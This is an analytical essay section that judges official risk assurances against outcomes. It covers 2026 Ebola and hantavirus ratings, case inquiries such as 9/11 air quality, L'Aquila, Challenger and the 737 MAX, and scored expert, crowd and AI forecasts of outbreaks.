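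Uganda is a useful comparison because it faced the same virus at the same time. New Vision's *Ebola in Uganda is 'under control'* (2026) quoted Kaseya as saying on 11 June that the outbreak there was "really under control". That assurance held. Uganda found its last case of that outbreak on 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports 20 cases and two deaths in total, with the outbreak's end confirmed on 27 August.

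By late May, contact tracing was far more complete in Uganda than in Congo. In its report of 29 May, WHO counted nine confirmed cases and 436 contacts in Uganda, or nearly 50 contacts per case. In Congo it counted 2,635 contacts for 125 confirmed and 906 suspected cases. That is 21 contacts per confirmed case, but only about three per case if most of the suspected patients really had Ebola. Many turned out not to, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. Uganda also had far fewer patients and no comparable war, so the contrast is weak evidence of which country's health workers were more skilled.

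### "Low" in Europe and the United States

The risk ratings for people far from Congo have held so far. ECDC considered sustained spread in Europe very unlikely because hospitals would probably identify and isolate cases quickly. It expected few imported cases, since only a small number of patients had come to Europe even during the West African epidemic, most of them by medical evacuation.

That forecast has been about right. In June a doctor fell ill while returning to France from Congo. *An imported case of Bundibugyo virus infection, France, June 2026* (Mailhe, Pannetier and colleagues, 2026) reports five low-risk contacts and no further infections. Medical teams also flew two American patients to Germany and, in November, a British doctor to an isolation unit in London. Officials there again said that the risk to the wider public "remains low" (News Anyway's *UK doctor with Ebola flown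 home from DRC* (2026)).

One imported Ebola case in Kenya led to eight more, and two of the nine patients died. Nigeria had a single imported case and no onward spread. As of 17 November, neither country had reported further cases, and both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over, according to WHO (2026). ECDC's *Importation of Ebola cases to Kenya and Nigeria* (2026) kept its risk rating for Europe at low. That seems fair, but Kenya's cluster is a reminder that a single missed patient can infect several people even when the outbreak soon stops.

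The CDC's rating of 5 June covered three months and proved correct. There were still no known cases in the United States on 5 November, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative (2026). This success is harder to interpret because the count partly reflects where officials allowed people to go. The government barred many recent travellers from the region, and the two American patients went to Germany, whereas American hospitals had treated several evacuated patients in 2014.

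Richard and colleagues had also written that keeping the risk to the United States low would require enough resources to control the outbreak in Congo. The outbreak is still not under control, yet the risk has apparently stayed low. Either American hospitals and border measures provide more protection than the assessment assumed, or no imported case has yet tested them.

### Comparing the cases

Access to cases separates the assurances that held from those that failed better than familiarity with the pathogen or the speaker's stake does. Where an assurance held, officials could generally find the patients and most of their contacts, and where one failed, they either couldn't look or wouldn't let others look. Ebola was equally well known in Guinea and in Dallas, and every speaker had a stake. Swine flu is an awkward case, because officials had good access to the soldiers but had not measured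 whether the virus could spread outside a barracks. The entries below are judgments made with hindsight, and a different observer might change several of them.

| Statement | Known pathogen? | Transmission measured? | Access to cases | Speaker's stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British beef is safe, 1990 | No | No | Human infections undetectable for years | Ministry responsible for farming as well as food | Failed |
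| Swine flu may cause a pandemic, 1976 | Partly | Not outside the base | Good | Blame for any deaths without a vaccine | False alarm |
| SARS is under control in China, April 2003 | No | Partly | Officials blocked it | Tourism, trade and political standing | Failed |
| The world has contained SARS, July 2003 | Yes, by then | Yes | Good | WHO's reputation | Held |
| Ebola in Guinea is relatively small, April 2014 | Yes | In smaller outbreaks | Poor | Relations with member governments | Failed as reassurance |
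| Ebola will not spread widely in the US, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Good | CDC's reputation | Held; two nurses infected |
| Andes virus poses a low risk to the public, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, with wide disagreement | Good, from a passenger list | Avoiding alarm; agencies' reputations | Held |
| "We will stop" Ebola in Congo, May 2026 | Yes, but rare | Little | Poor | Raising funds and public trust | Undecided; over 12,500 cases |
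| Ebola is under control in Uganda, June 2026 | Yes, but rare | Little | Good | Credit for the response | Held |
| Ebola poses a low risk in Europe and the US, 2026 | Yes, but rare | Mostly from other types of Ebola | Good for known imports | Avoiding alarm; agencies' reputations | Held so far |

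## Inquiries into assurances about earthquakes, air, finance and machines

How a hazard turns out rarely reveals whether officials believed their own assurances. Investigators can sometimes find out, because they can demand emails, drafts and test records and question the people who wrote them. They usually start work after a disaster, so their reports can't show how often assurances fail, but they can show where a particular assurance went wrong.

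The five cases below show four kinds of failure: officials lacked data, they used a wrong model of the hazard, someone changed the message before it reached the public, or the assessor depended on the maker of the hazard. Most of the cases involve more than one.

### New York's air after 11 September 2001

The collapse of the World Trade Center covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete, and fires burned at the site until December. On 18 September Christine Todd Whitman, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, compared her statement with the laboratory records and concluded that the agency had too little data to say the air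 was safe.

| Pollutant in outdoor air | Sampling began | First results |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 12 September | 13 September |
| Benzene | 16 September | 17 September |
| PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) | 16 September | 28 September |
| Dioxin | 16 September | 28 September |
| Fine and coarse particles | 21 September | 4 October |

Even the asbestos results were not very reassuring. More than a quarter of the dust samples contained over 1 percent asbestos, the level the EPA treated as a warning sign. That level was only the smallest amount the test could measure, and dust below it could still be dangerous. Laboratories also couldn't analyse 24 of the first 69 air samples with their most sensitive method because particles had clogged the filters, a sign of very dirty air.

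EPA officials told the investigators that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults who were not working at the site. The press releases did tell rescue workers to take precautions, but they generally left out the other limits, which a parent sweeping dust out of a child's bedroom needed to know.

The White House influenced the wording of EPA press releases. For several weeks the agency could not issue one without approval from an official at the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president. One draft warned that asbestos samples raised a concern for people returning to offices near Water Street the following Monday. The official told the EPA to remove this warning and add a quotation from the head of the federal workplace safety agency, who said it was safe to go back to work in the financial district. The EPA made every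 change the official suggested. Its press chief said the official had also removed advice to have homes professionally cleaned.

The EPA's chief of staff said that the desire to reopen Wall Street was one consideration in preparing the releases, along with national security. Lawrence Journal-World's *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports* reported that President Bush's senior environmental adviser defended the White House's role on security grounds. The EPA replied to its inspector general that such coordination was normal in a catastrophe, that Whitman had been answering public fears about asbestos, and that the agency had put its monitoring data online. The inspector general found no evidence that the agency had tried to hide results.

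Whitman's statement may have been roughly right for the people it was meant to cover. A draft EPA evaluation, completed more than a year later, found that outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general public after the first few days. Rescue and recovery workers fared much worse, and 78 percent of those in an early sample had suffered lung ailments. A federal health programme has since enrolled more than 100,000 responders, residents and local workers. Many of them were caught in the first dust cloud or worked on the debris, so their illnesses don't show whether the outdoor air was safe a week later. Either way, the statement was over-reassuring, because nobody had measured most of what people were breathing.

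### A television interview in L'Aquila

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official announced the experts' view before they had met. Small earthquakes had shaken the area since October 2008, and an amateur seismologist was alarming residents by predicting a large one. On 30 March 2009 the regional civil protection agency said it expected no more shocks, but a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

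*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes trial records of a phone call from Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, to Daniela Stati, the regional councillor in charge. Bertolaso told Stati that her staff must never rule out further earthquakes. He then said he would send the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", because "we want to reassure and calm people". He told her the seismologists would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 release energy, so the big one will never come.

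This theory was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 tremor, so a hundred of the smaller tremors would release less than 4 percent of the larger earthquake's energy.

The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March and agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a stronger one was unlikely. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, added that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later, and that stronger buildings and better planning were the only defence. A press conference followed, but the media instead broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded a few hours before the meeting. Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* reported that he said in it that, according to the scientific community, there was "no danger" because of the continuing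 discharge of energy. He also recommended drinking a glass of Montepulciano instead of worrying.

On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them would have gone outside after the earlier tremors that night if officials had not reassured them.

The experts' word "unlikely" was defensible, but the assurance of "no danger" denied a small and uncertain risk. An international commission that Italy's government set up after the disaster reported in 2011 that a swarm of small earthquakes can greatly raise the chance of a large one, though that chance typically stays below 1 percent a day.

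In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge condemned their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation", according to Physics World, and held that they should have considered how weak the city's buildings were. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014, reasoning that they had only advised the Civil Protection Department, which alone was responsible for informing the public. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but cut his sentence to two years, suspended, as Mackinnon (2014) reported. The Supreme Court confirmed the scientists' acquittals in November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial (ANSA, *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial*, 2016).

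The charges concerned how the scientists assessed the risk and informed the public, so Imperiale and Vanclay reject the common press description of a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. They call the meeting a political stunt, and cite trial evidence that Barberi and another participant phoned Bertolaso that night to say it had gone "as instructed". This evidence is suggestive, but the appeal court found no proof that the scientists knew officials would use their advice for a public statement.

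Courts have also struggled to decide how much harm the reassurance did. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* objects that the first trial never made clear whether the meeting, the press conference or the interview had caused the deaths. A civil court later ordered the state to compensate families because De Bernardinis's words had kept people indoors (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*). In another case, judges attributed seven students' deaths to their own decisions (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*).

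### "Likely to be contained"

By March 2007, many Americans with poor credit were failing to repay their home loans, known as subprime mortgages. On 28 March, Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the effect on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained". He also said that the situation needed close watching, according to Fox News' *Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke Says Mortgage Troubles Warrant Close Watching*. Bernanke gave the assurance himself, and nobody appears to have distorted it.

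In *The economic outlook*, Bernanke (2007) pointed out that borrowers with good credit or fixed interest rates were still paying their mortgages. But current payments are weak evidence about later defaults, just as an absence of cases during a long incubation period is weak evidence about later illness.

Simple arithmetic also seemed to support him. Subprime mortgages came to about $1.3 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the loss would have been about $325 billion. American shareholders lose roughly that much when the stock market falls by 2 percent, usually with little effect on the economy.

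The calculation leaves out who bears the loss. Banks and investment funds had borrowed money to buy securities backed by these mortgages, and they had to renew much of that borrowing every few days or weeks. Once lenders could not tell which institutions were in trouble, they lent less to sound ones too. At a later hearing the committee's chairman, Charles Schumer, told Bernanke that the subprime mess "has not been contained", according to the Joint Economic Committee. By April 2008 the Fed had helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, and Bernanke was telling the committee that a recession was possible (The Washington Times (2008)), though one had already begun the previous December.

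Bernanke almost certainly believed the assurance. Transcripts of the Fed's private meetings show him telling colleagues in December 2007 that he did not expect any major financial institution to come close to insolvency. In 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that policymakers had thought the financial system had spread its risks widely when it had concentrated them. The commission split largely along party lines, so its conclusions about blame need some caution, but the transcripts support this finding.

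### One in 100,000

NASA operated the space shuttle and also judged whether it was safe to fly. On 28 January 1986 hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

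The record of earlier rockets made that figure hard to believe. Feynman cited nearly 2,900 launches, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. NASA officials replied that a vehicle carrying people must have a probability of success very close to 1. They were treating a safety requirement as evidence that the shuttle met it.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions, the last in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, with 14 deaths. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been 39 percent. Two losses are too few to measure the risk precisely, and NASA changed the shuttle after each one, but they are enough to rule out the managers' estimate.

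Managers had also misread the damage that hot gas did to the seals on earlier flights. Because the gas had burned only a third of the way through one seal, they said the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to burn at all. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in weather colder than at any previous launch. Their own managers overruled them after NASA objected, and the commission found that the officials who made the final decision never learned of the advice.

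Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their estimate of the risk. They might have exaggerated to protect the agency's funding, or been sincere but almost completely out of touch with their engineers. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, the commission put his findings in an appendix, which was missing from the version of the report it gave President Reagan.

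### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had calculated the danger of the Boeing 737 MAX and still let it fly. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond. A month after the crash, Boeing told the public that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown.

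In an internal estimate dated 3 December 2018, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years if Boeing did not fix the 737 Max software, even with the reminder to pilots. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which published the results of its investigation in 2020, obtained the estimate. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the FAA later said it had used the analysis to confirm that it was right to issue the reminder.

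The agency expected a fix by July 2019, so it may have thought the risk in the meantime was tolerable. Fifteen crashes over 30 years in the expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Perhaps 350 aircraft would fly about 200 aircraft-years in total before July, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2 percent. But the whole fleet had probably flown fewer than 200 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash, so at the same rate the chance of a crash in that period was also at most about 2 percent. That one had happened anyway was a good reason to suspect that the true rate was much higher.

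The weakest part of the estimate was its assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react to the fault in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. Knowing about the test would have given the FAA reason to run more, although one pilot's slow reaction does not establish a failure rate.

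The FAA depended on Boeing for much of its information. It had delegated final approval of MCAS to the company, and its certification engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing had greatly increased the software's power to push the nose down without submitting the certification documents for the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told investigators they did not (AIN (2020)). The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found that the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA were not independent enough of the company.

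Boeing had a financial incentive to describe the MCAS software as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the old model and the new one, and the House committee calculated that this could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to a 2013 internal email summarising a Boeing meeting, stressing that the software was new might lead to more certification work and training. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing wrote to the FAA that the differences due to MCAS did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety.

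The FAA was just as reassuring. In February 2019 its safety chief, Ali Bahrami, briefed two members of Congress, and the agency described the crash as a "one-off". Bahrami later said he did not know the details of the December estimate, and the FAA refused to tell the committee which of its leaders knew them.

On 10 March a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The next day the FAA announced that it had no data to support any conclusion or action. The Independent reported that some FAA engineers wanted to ground the aircraft immediately, and that one analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days. That analysis was unfinished and no manager had reviewed it, so the figure was uncertain. The agency waited for flight data and grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other countries had done so. The inspector general found that the delay was consistent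 with the FAA's usual procedures but called them outdated, as CNN (2023) reported. A National Academy of Sciences review also found gaps in the FAA's method of estimating risk, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

The evidence that a speaker knew its assurance was misleading is stronger for Boeing than for any of the others. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that when Boeing publicly vouched for the aircraft, it had already classed MCAS as an ongoing safety issue and was redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the finding.

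### Sorting the failures

| Assurance | Missing data | Wrong model | Altered message | Dependent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's air is safe | Most pollutants not yet measured | A detection limit used as a warning level | White House removed cautions | No |
| No danger in L'Aquila | Nobody can predict earthquakes | Small tremors prevent large ones | Interview replaced the experts' advice | No |
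| Subprime trouble is likely to be contained | Who would bear the losses | Small losses do little damage | No | No |
| A shuttle disaster is a 1 in 100,000 event | Only 24 earlier flights | Damage taken for a safety margin | Engineers' advice never reached the top | NASA judged its own vehicle |
| The 737 MAX is safe to fly | FAA not told of the simulator test | 99 in 100 pilots will cope | FAA kept its crash estimate internal | Boeing did part of the FAA's work |

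Dishonesty explains fewer of these failures than a suspicious reader might expect. Bernanke was as confident in private as in public, and a wrong model can completely mislead a sincere expert, as the comparison with scrapie misled the scientists who advised on BSE. It is easier to show that a message was altered, because the original assessment often includes the caution that was left out. An assessor who isn't independent can cause the other three faults. When a company tests its own product, as AI companies do with their models, it can choose the assumptions, withhold awkward results and write the summary that the regulator reads.

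An attentive outsider could have noticed some of these faults at the time. The EPA published its monitoring results, so anyone who looked in September 2001 could have seen that they included none for fine particles. The failure record of earlier rockets was public, and Bernanke gave his reasons publicly. But nobody outside the agencies and companies could have seen the White House's edits or Boeing's simulator test. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes became public at a congressional hearing on 11 December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

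## Expert forecasts scored against outcomes

Some researchers have asked experts for numerical forecasts during an outbreak and checked them afterwards. This comes closer to showing how good expert judgment about a new hazard usually is than inquiries into disasters or ratings such as "low at this time", which cannot show it.

### Four questions in April 2020

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Nearly all answered between 7 and 12 April 2020, about two weeks into Britain's first lockdown. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and included 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. Everyone answered four questions about the end of the year and, for each answer, gave a range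 they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the truth.

| By 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
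| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts' median forecast of deaths was 40 percent of the true figure, and the public's was 27 percent. The public expected far fewer infections than occurred and a much higher death rate among those infected, and these two errors partly cancelled out in its forecast of deaths.

On average, well-calibrated forecasters' ranges would have contained three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's contained 0.5. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did little better, averaging 0.7.

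The test was somewhat harsh on all participants. Only the number of deaths was a count, and the researchers derived the other three answers from fatality rates that Imperial College estimated in October 2020. The questions were also closely related, so someone who misjudged the epidemic would tend to miss several. Participants had to give a best guess before their range, which usually makes ranges narrower. The death toll also depended partly on what the government would do over the next eight months, which no epidemiologist could know.

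### Thirteen surveys of American modellers

McAndrew and Reich (2022, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*) ran weekly surveys of American experts in modelling infectious disease from mid-February to mid-May 2020, and sent the results to state and federal health agencies. Forty-one experts took part, with 15 to 22 answering in any one week.

At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by Sunday. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast was on average 51 percent too low. Over the next nine, the average error was 2.5 percent, although overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that figure. The feedback that experts began receiving on their forecasts on 9 March may have helped, but slower growth in April also made forecasting easier.

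The experts also underestimated how much of the epidemic was hidden. In surveys from March and April, their median estimates were that tests had found between 6 and 16 percent of infections. According to models fitted a year later, the true share might have been as low as 0.1 percent at first. European officials had made a similar mistake in February, though the American experts at least assumed that tests were missing most infections.

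The outside experts did better on the eventual death toll. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year at 45 percent, and on 30 March they put it at 46 percent. The next day, government scientists announced a high-end estimate of 240,000, which was close to the middle of the outside experts' range. The toll for the year was 336,802 by one count and 379,705 by the CDC's.

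### Why the same forecasts both hit and missed

McAndrew and Reich combined the forecasts in a linear pool, an average of probability distributions. For most of the early questions, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest number. The researchers turned these into a triangular distribution that peaked at the most likely number, then averaged the experts' distributions with equal weight. If one expert expects 100 to 200 cases and another expects 1,000 to 2,000, the pool covers both ranges. It can therefore be wide even when every expert is overconfident.

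The pool's 90 percent intervals contained the reported number of cases in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich therefore suspected that the intervals were too wide, but perfectly calibrated intervals would do the same about a quarter of the time.

Recchia and colleagues seem to contradict this record. They point out that case counts twice exceeded the 80 percent intervals published from the survey of 16–17 March. The interval for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, and the count was 33,404. The interval for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

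Both accounts can be right. The forecast for 29 March was made almost two weeks ahead, so it was not one of the 13 end-of-week forecasts. The forecast for 22 March was one of them, but its 80 percent interval could have missed the count of 33,404 while its 90 percent interval included it. An 80 percent interval leaves out the top 10 percent of the pool's probability, and a 90 percent interval leaves out only the top 5 percent, so this would happen if between 5 and 10 percent of the probability lay above the count. Two of the 18 experts could have produced this result by each putting two-thirds of their probability above that number. The 90 percent interval therefore probably included the count because a few pessimists raised its upper end, not because the typical expert expected the surge.

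### Ebola and the opposite error

Forecasts published during the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic were too high more often than too low. Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian (2020), in *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions*, checked 35 forecasts from 17 studies. Only 13, or 37 percent, came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths. Twenty-five were too high, including one for Liberia that was about 96 times the true figure.

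The forecasters were less alarmist than this tally suggests. Twelve of the forecasts were worst-case scenarios that assumed no control measures, and 11 of those were too high, as expected once measures began. Of the other 23 forecasts, 14 were too high and nine too low. Most of the studies forecast cases rather than deaths, so Nadella and colleagues converted cases to deaths, assuming that half of patients died if a study gave no fatality rate. Reported deaths were only about 40 percent of reported cases, so under that assumption even a perfect forecast of cases would have counted as about 25 percent too high. Still, four of the seven best-case scenarios, which assumed that every measure would be in place, were also too high.

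The best-known figure, 1.4 million cases, came from the CDC in September 2014. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated how many cases Liberia and Sierra Leone would have by 20 January 2015 without additional interventions or changes in people's behaviour, such as safer burials. Cases were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, 8,000 cases at the end of September would become about 390,000 by 20 January, and faster growth in Liberia raised the model's total to 550,000.

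The CDC team then multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. They based this multiplier on a single day, 28 August, by comparing the number of hospital beds in use in their model with experts' estimates of the real number.

*Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) reports that the three worst-hit countries, including Guinea, had reported 22,092 cases by 25 January. Even multiplied by 2.5, that total is about 55,000, or 4 percent of the projection.

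The 1.4 million was a projection of what would happen if certain conditions held, and governments acted to prevent those conditions, so it is not quite fair to call it a failed forecast. CDC's *Questions and Answers* described the estimates as "a warning and a call to action", and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the response grew.

However, the response may not explain the whole gap. Washington and Meltzer (2015) report in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* that the model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October without further action, but only 6,525 were reported. They estimated that Ebola treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the difference. Community care and safer behaviour account for some of the rest, but the estimate came from the same model,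 so it can't show how much of the gap was the model's own error. According to Akst's *Study*, a news report on a later analysis, Aaron King, a mathematical biologist at the University of Michigan, attributed the gap to inappropriate forecasting methods as well as the successful response.

The model was accurate over short periods. About two weeks after the last data it used, its estimates were within 9 percent of reported cases in both countries. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate, but the projection that made headlines covered almost five months.

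### Crowds and markets

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from anyone and score them once the outcome is known. On Metaculus, one of the largest, participants compete on accuracy. Markets such as Polymarket let people bet money on outcomes, so the price of a bet serves as a rough probability.

In early May 2020, the American modellers and the Metaculus crowd each forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. The modellers' median was 256,000, with an 80 percent interval of 118,000 to 1.2 million. The crowd's median was 197,000, with an interval of 120,000 to 460,000. Both intervals contained the outcome, but the modellers' median was closer to it.

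Crowds forecast well once there was plenty of data. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, pooled forecasts from 404 people on two platforms in the first half of 2021 and compared them with a combination of up to 48 computer models. For weekly cases, the average error was about 33 percent for both. For deaths, it was 7 percent for the crowd and 10 percent for the models, though this rests on only six forecasts of each kind. The crowd's average error was much higher, at 57 percent, for how common new variants would become. This result is more relevant than the others to a new hazard because variants were the least familiar part of the epidemic.

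The 2022 mpox outbreak was a better test of how well a crowd forecasts something new. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,275 Metaculus forecasts from 442 people, beginning in the month that health authorities detected the outbreak. Most individuals underestimated the outbreak's size. The pooled forecast beat three simple statistical models at two to eight weeks ahead, but at one week ahead it did worse than a model that assumed no trend.

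The crowd's intervals also stayed wide when they should have narrowed. A week before the deadline for a question about Canada, the crowd gave a 10 percent chance that the final total would be 38 cases or fewer, although Canada had already reported 260. The platform didn't let anyone assign a probability of zero, and it collected some forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which may have led people to submit wider ranges than they intended.

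One, two and three weeks before WHO declared mpox an international emergency, the crowd put the chance of a declaration at about 40 percent. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored better, but we can learn little about a forecaster from one event, and WHO's own advisers were divided.

Forecasts about hantavirus in May 2026 varied widely at first. Polymarket's price for a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 peaked at 38 percent on 5 May, the day before the CDC called the risk to Americans "extremely low", according to OutbreakWatch's *mv hondius*, an unofficial tracker. OutbreakWatch's *Hantavirus* reports that the price later settled at 9 percent, with $2.2 million traded. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *What will happen related to the Hantavirus in 2026?* lists similar questions at 4 to 5 percent.

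The forecasters in Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026) were less alarmed. On 15 May they gave a 2 percent chance that WHO would declare an emergency over hantavirus that year, and a 15 percent chance that the outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers. They thought further cases could come from lapses in quarantine or from contacts exposed before quarantine began.

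Nobody off the ship became infected, so the officials and the Metaculus forecasters were much closer to what happened than the market was at its peak. But the outcome doesn't show whether 2 percent was a better forecast than 9 percent, because an outbreak with either chance of becoming a pandemic would usually end without one. Prices for unlikely events also tend to stay too high, since a trader who bets against a pandemic at 4 percent has to tie up 96 cents for months to earn 4 cents.

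### AI forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on general questions about world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a smaller gap than chance would usually produce between two equally good teams. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot when scored individually.

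In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question in the cup was whether hantavirus would infect at least five people who had not been passengers.

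These contests cover politics, prices and many other subjects, so they don't show how well AI would do in the first two weeks of an outbreak of an unknown disease, when case reports are misleading. But AI has made independent forecasts much easier to get. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A journalist could now get a forecast during a press conference and compare it with the official's assurance.

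### Direction, width and pooling

The experts' forecasts were too low for COVID-19 and too high for Ebola, so they show no fixed tendency towards optimism or alarm. Both errors could come from expecting the present to continue. In the mpox study, the number people thought most likely tended to follow the latest reported count, which is too low when an outbreak is growing. The Ebola modellers instead extended the current growth rate, which gives too high a forecast once people start to respond. Earlier outbreaks fit the same pattern. Nadella and colleagues found a forecast of 4,432 SARS cases in Canada, where there were 188, and forecasts of 2,000 to 2,500 H1N1 influenza cases in the United States, where there were about 100,000. Underestimation is the more relevant error for an assurance given in the first weeks of an outbreak, because counts lag furthest behind infections then.

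Individual experts' ranges were too narrow in every part of the British survey. They contained the true value 36 to 57 percent of the time. If the experts' errors followed a bell curve, their ranges would have to be about one and a half to two and a half times as wide to contain it 75 percent of the time. The public's ranges would have to be roughly five to eleven times as wide. Wider ranges reflect the uncertainty better but can be less useful. At the end of March 2020, the American pool's 90 percent interval for deaths that year had an upper end of 1.7 million, which would not have helped a hospital decide how many beds to buy.

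Pooling forecasts helps most when some are too high and others too low. Suppose the truth is 400 cases and three experts forecast 100, 200 and 600. They are wrong by 233 on average, but the average of their forecasts, 300, is wrong by only 100. If they forecast 100, 200 and 300 instead, the average forecast is 200, which is wrong by 200, the same as their average error. Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, which is why the American pool was still 51 percent too low in its first four surveys.

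The pool was still a safer choice than any one expert. It was rarely the best forecast, but it ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions. McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to experts with better records, but this did not significantly improve the pool because nobody was consistently good. Choosing the best performers helped much more among AI forecasters. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, far more than the team of the best ten did.

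### How far this applies to officials

Few of these forecasters were officials who issue assurances. Most were academics, clinicians or volunteers who answered a questionnaire, often quickly and with no consequences for being wrong. An agency has a team, may have unpublished data, and can influence the outcome. It also has to consider how the public will react.

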